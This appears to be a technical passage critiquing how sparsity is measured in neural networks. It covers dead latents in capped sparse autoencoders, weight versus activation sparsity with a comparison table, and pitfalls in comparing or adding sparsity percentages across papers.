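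A high share of dead latents does not show that the model lost its features. With 62.7% dead, about 3,000 latents still fired on images that vary in only six ways, and the reconstruction error stayed stable. A more relevant measure is the number of latents closely tied to one of the known factors. On Shapes3D it fell from 905 to 328, which is some evidence of harm. For dSprites, the paper reports this number at a cap of 50 as 1,188 in one table and 328 in another. It also reports 1,188 at a cap of 500, so it is unclear whether the number dropped.

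None of this shows what deleting weights does. A cap on the number of active latents makes latents compete to be active, whereas pruning removes some of a unit's inputs without making it compete with other units. Frankle and Bau's experiments with a pruned image classifier are more relevant, and they showed no such collapse.

Roy and colleagues also compare two percentages that measure different things. They attribute the higher death rates under the L1 penalty to its higher sparsity, 99.5–99.6% compared with 90% for the cap. The 90% is the reduction in active latents, from 500 to 50. The share of all 8,192 latents that were silent rose from 93.9% to 99.4%. If the L1 figures are also shares of silent latents, the two methods were almost equally sparse, and sparsity explains much less of the difference in death rates.

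### Comparing percentages of different things

A layer with 90% of its weights at zero and a layer with 90% of its neurons silent can look equivalent, because both use about the same number of weights on one input. For the layer with 8,192 neurons and 4,194,304 weights, the other counts are very different:

| | 90% of weights are zero | 90% of neurons are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used on one input | about 419,000 | about 419,000 |
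| Weights per active neuron | about 51 | 512 |
| Weights used at least once over ten inputs | about 419,000 | about 2.7 million |
| Nonzero weights in the layer | about 419,000 | about 4.2 million |

The table assumes that all neurons in the weight-sparse layer are active and that the activation-sparse layer activates a random tenth of its neurons, chosen independently for each input. Real inputs on similar subjects would activate more of the same neurons, so the 2.7 million figure would be lower for them.

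Two models can both be called "99.9% sparse" even though one has sparse activations and the other has sparse weights. In the Sparse Transformer, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active, so at least 99.9% are inactive, but the weights are dense. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, about 99.9% of the weights are zero, but the cap on activations requires only 75% of activations to be zero.

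Two activation sparsity percentages may not be comparable either. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) separately counts the units that fire on one token, anywhere in a sequence of 512 tokens, and anywhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens. A unit that fires only once in the batch counts as active for the batch, even though it is inactive on nearly every token. The percentage also depends on the activation function, because with smooth functions the researcher has to decide which small activations count as zero.

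It is also a mistake to add the percentages of weights and activations set to zero, because the shares that remain multiply. When Yin and colleagues set half the weights and half the activations of LLaMA-2-7B to zero, the computer still had to load about 25% of the weights for each token.
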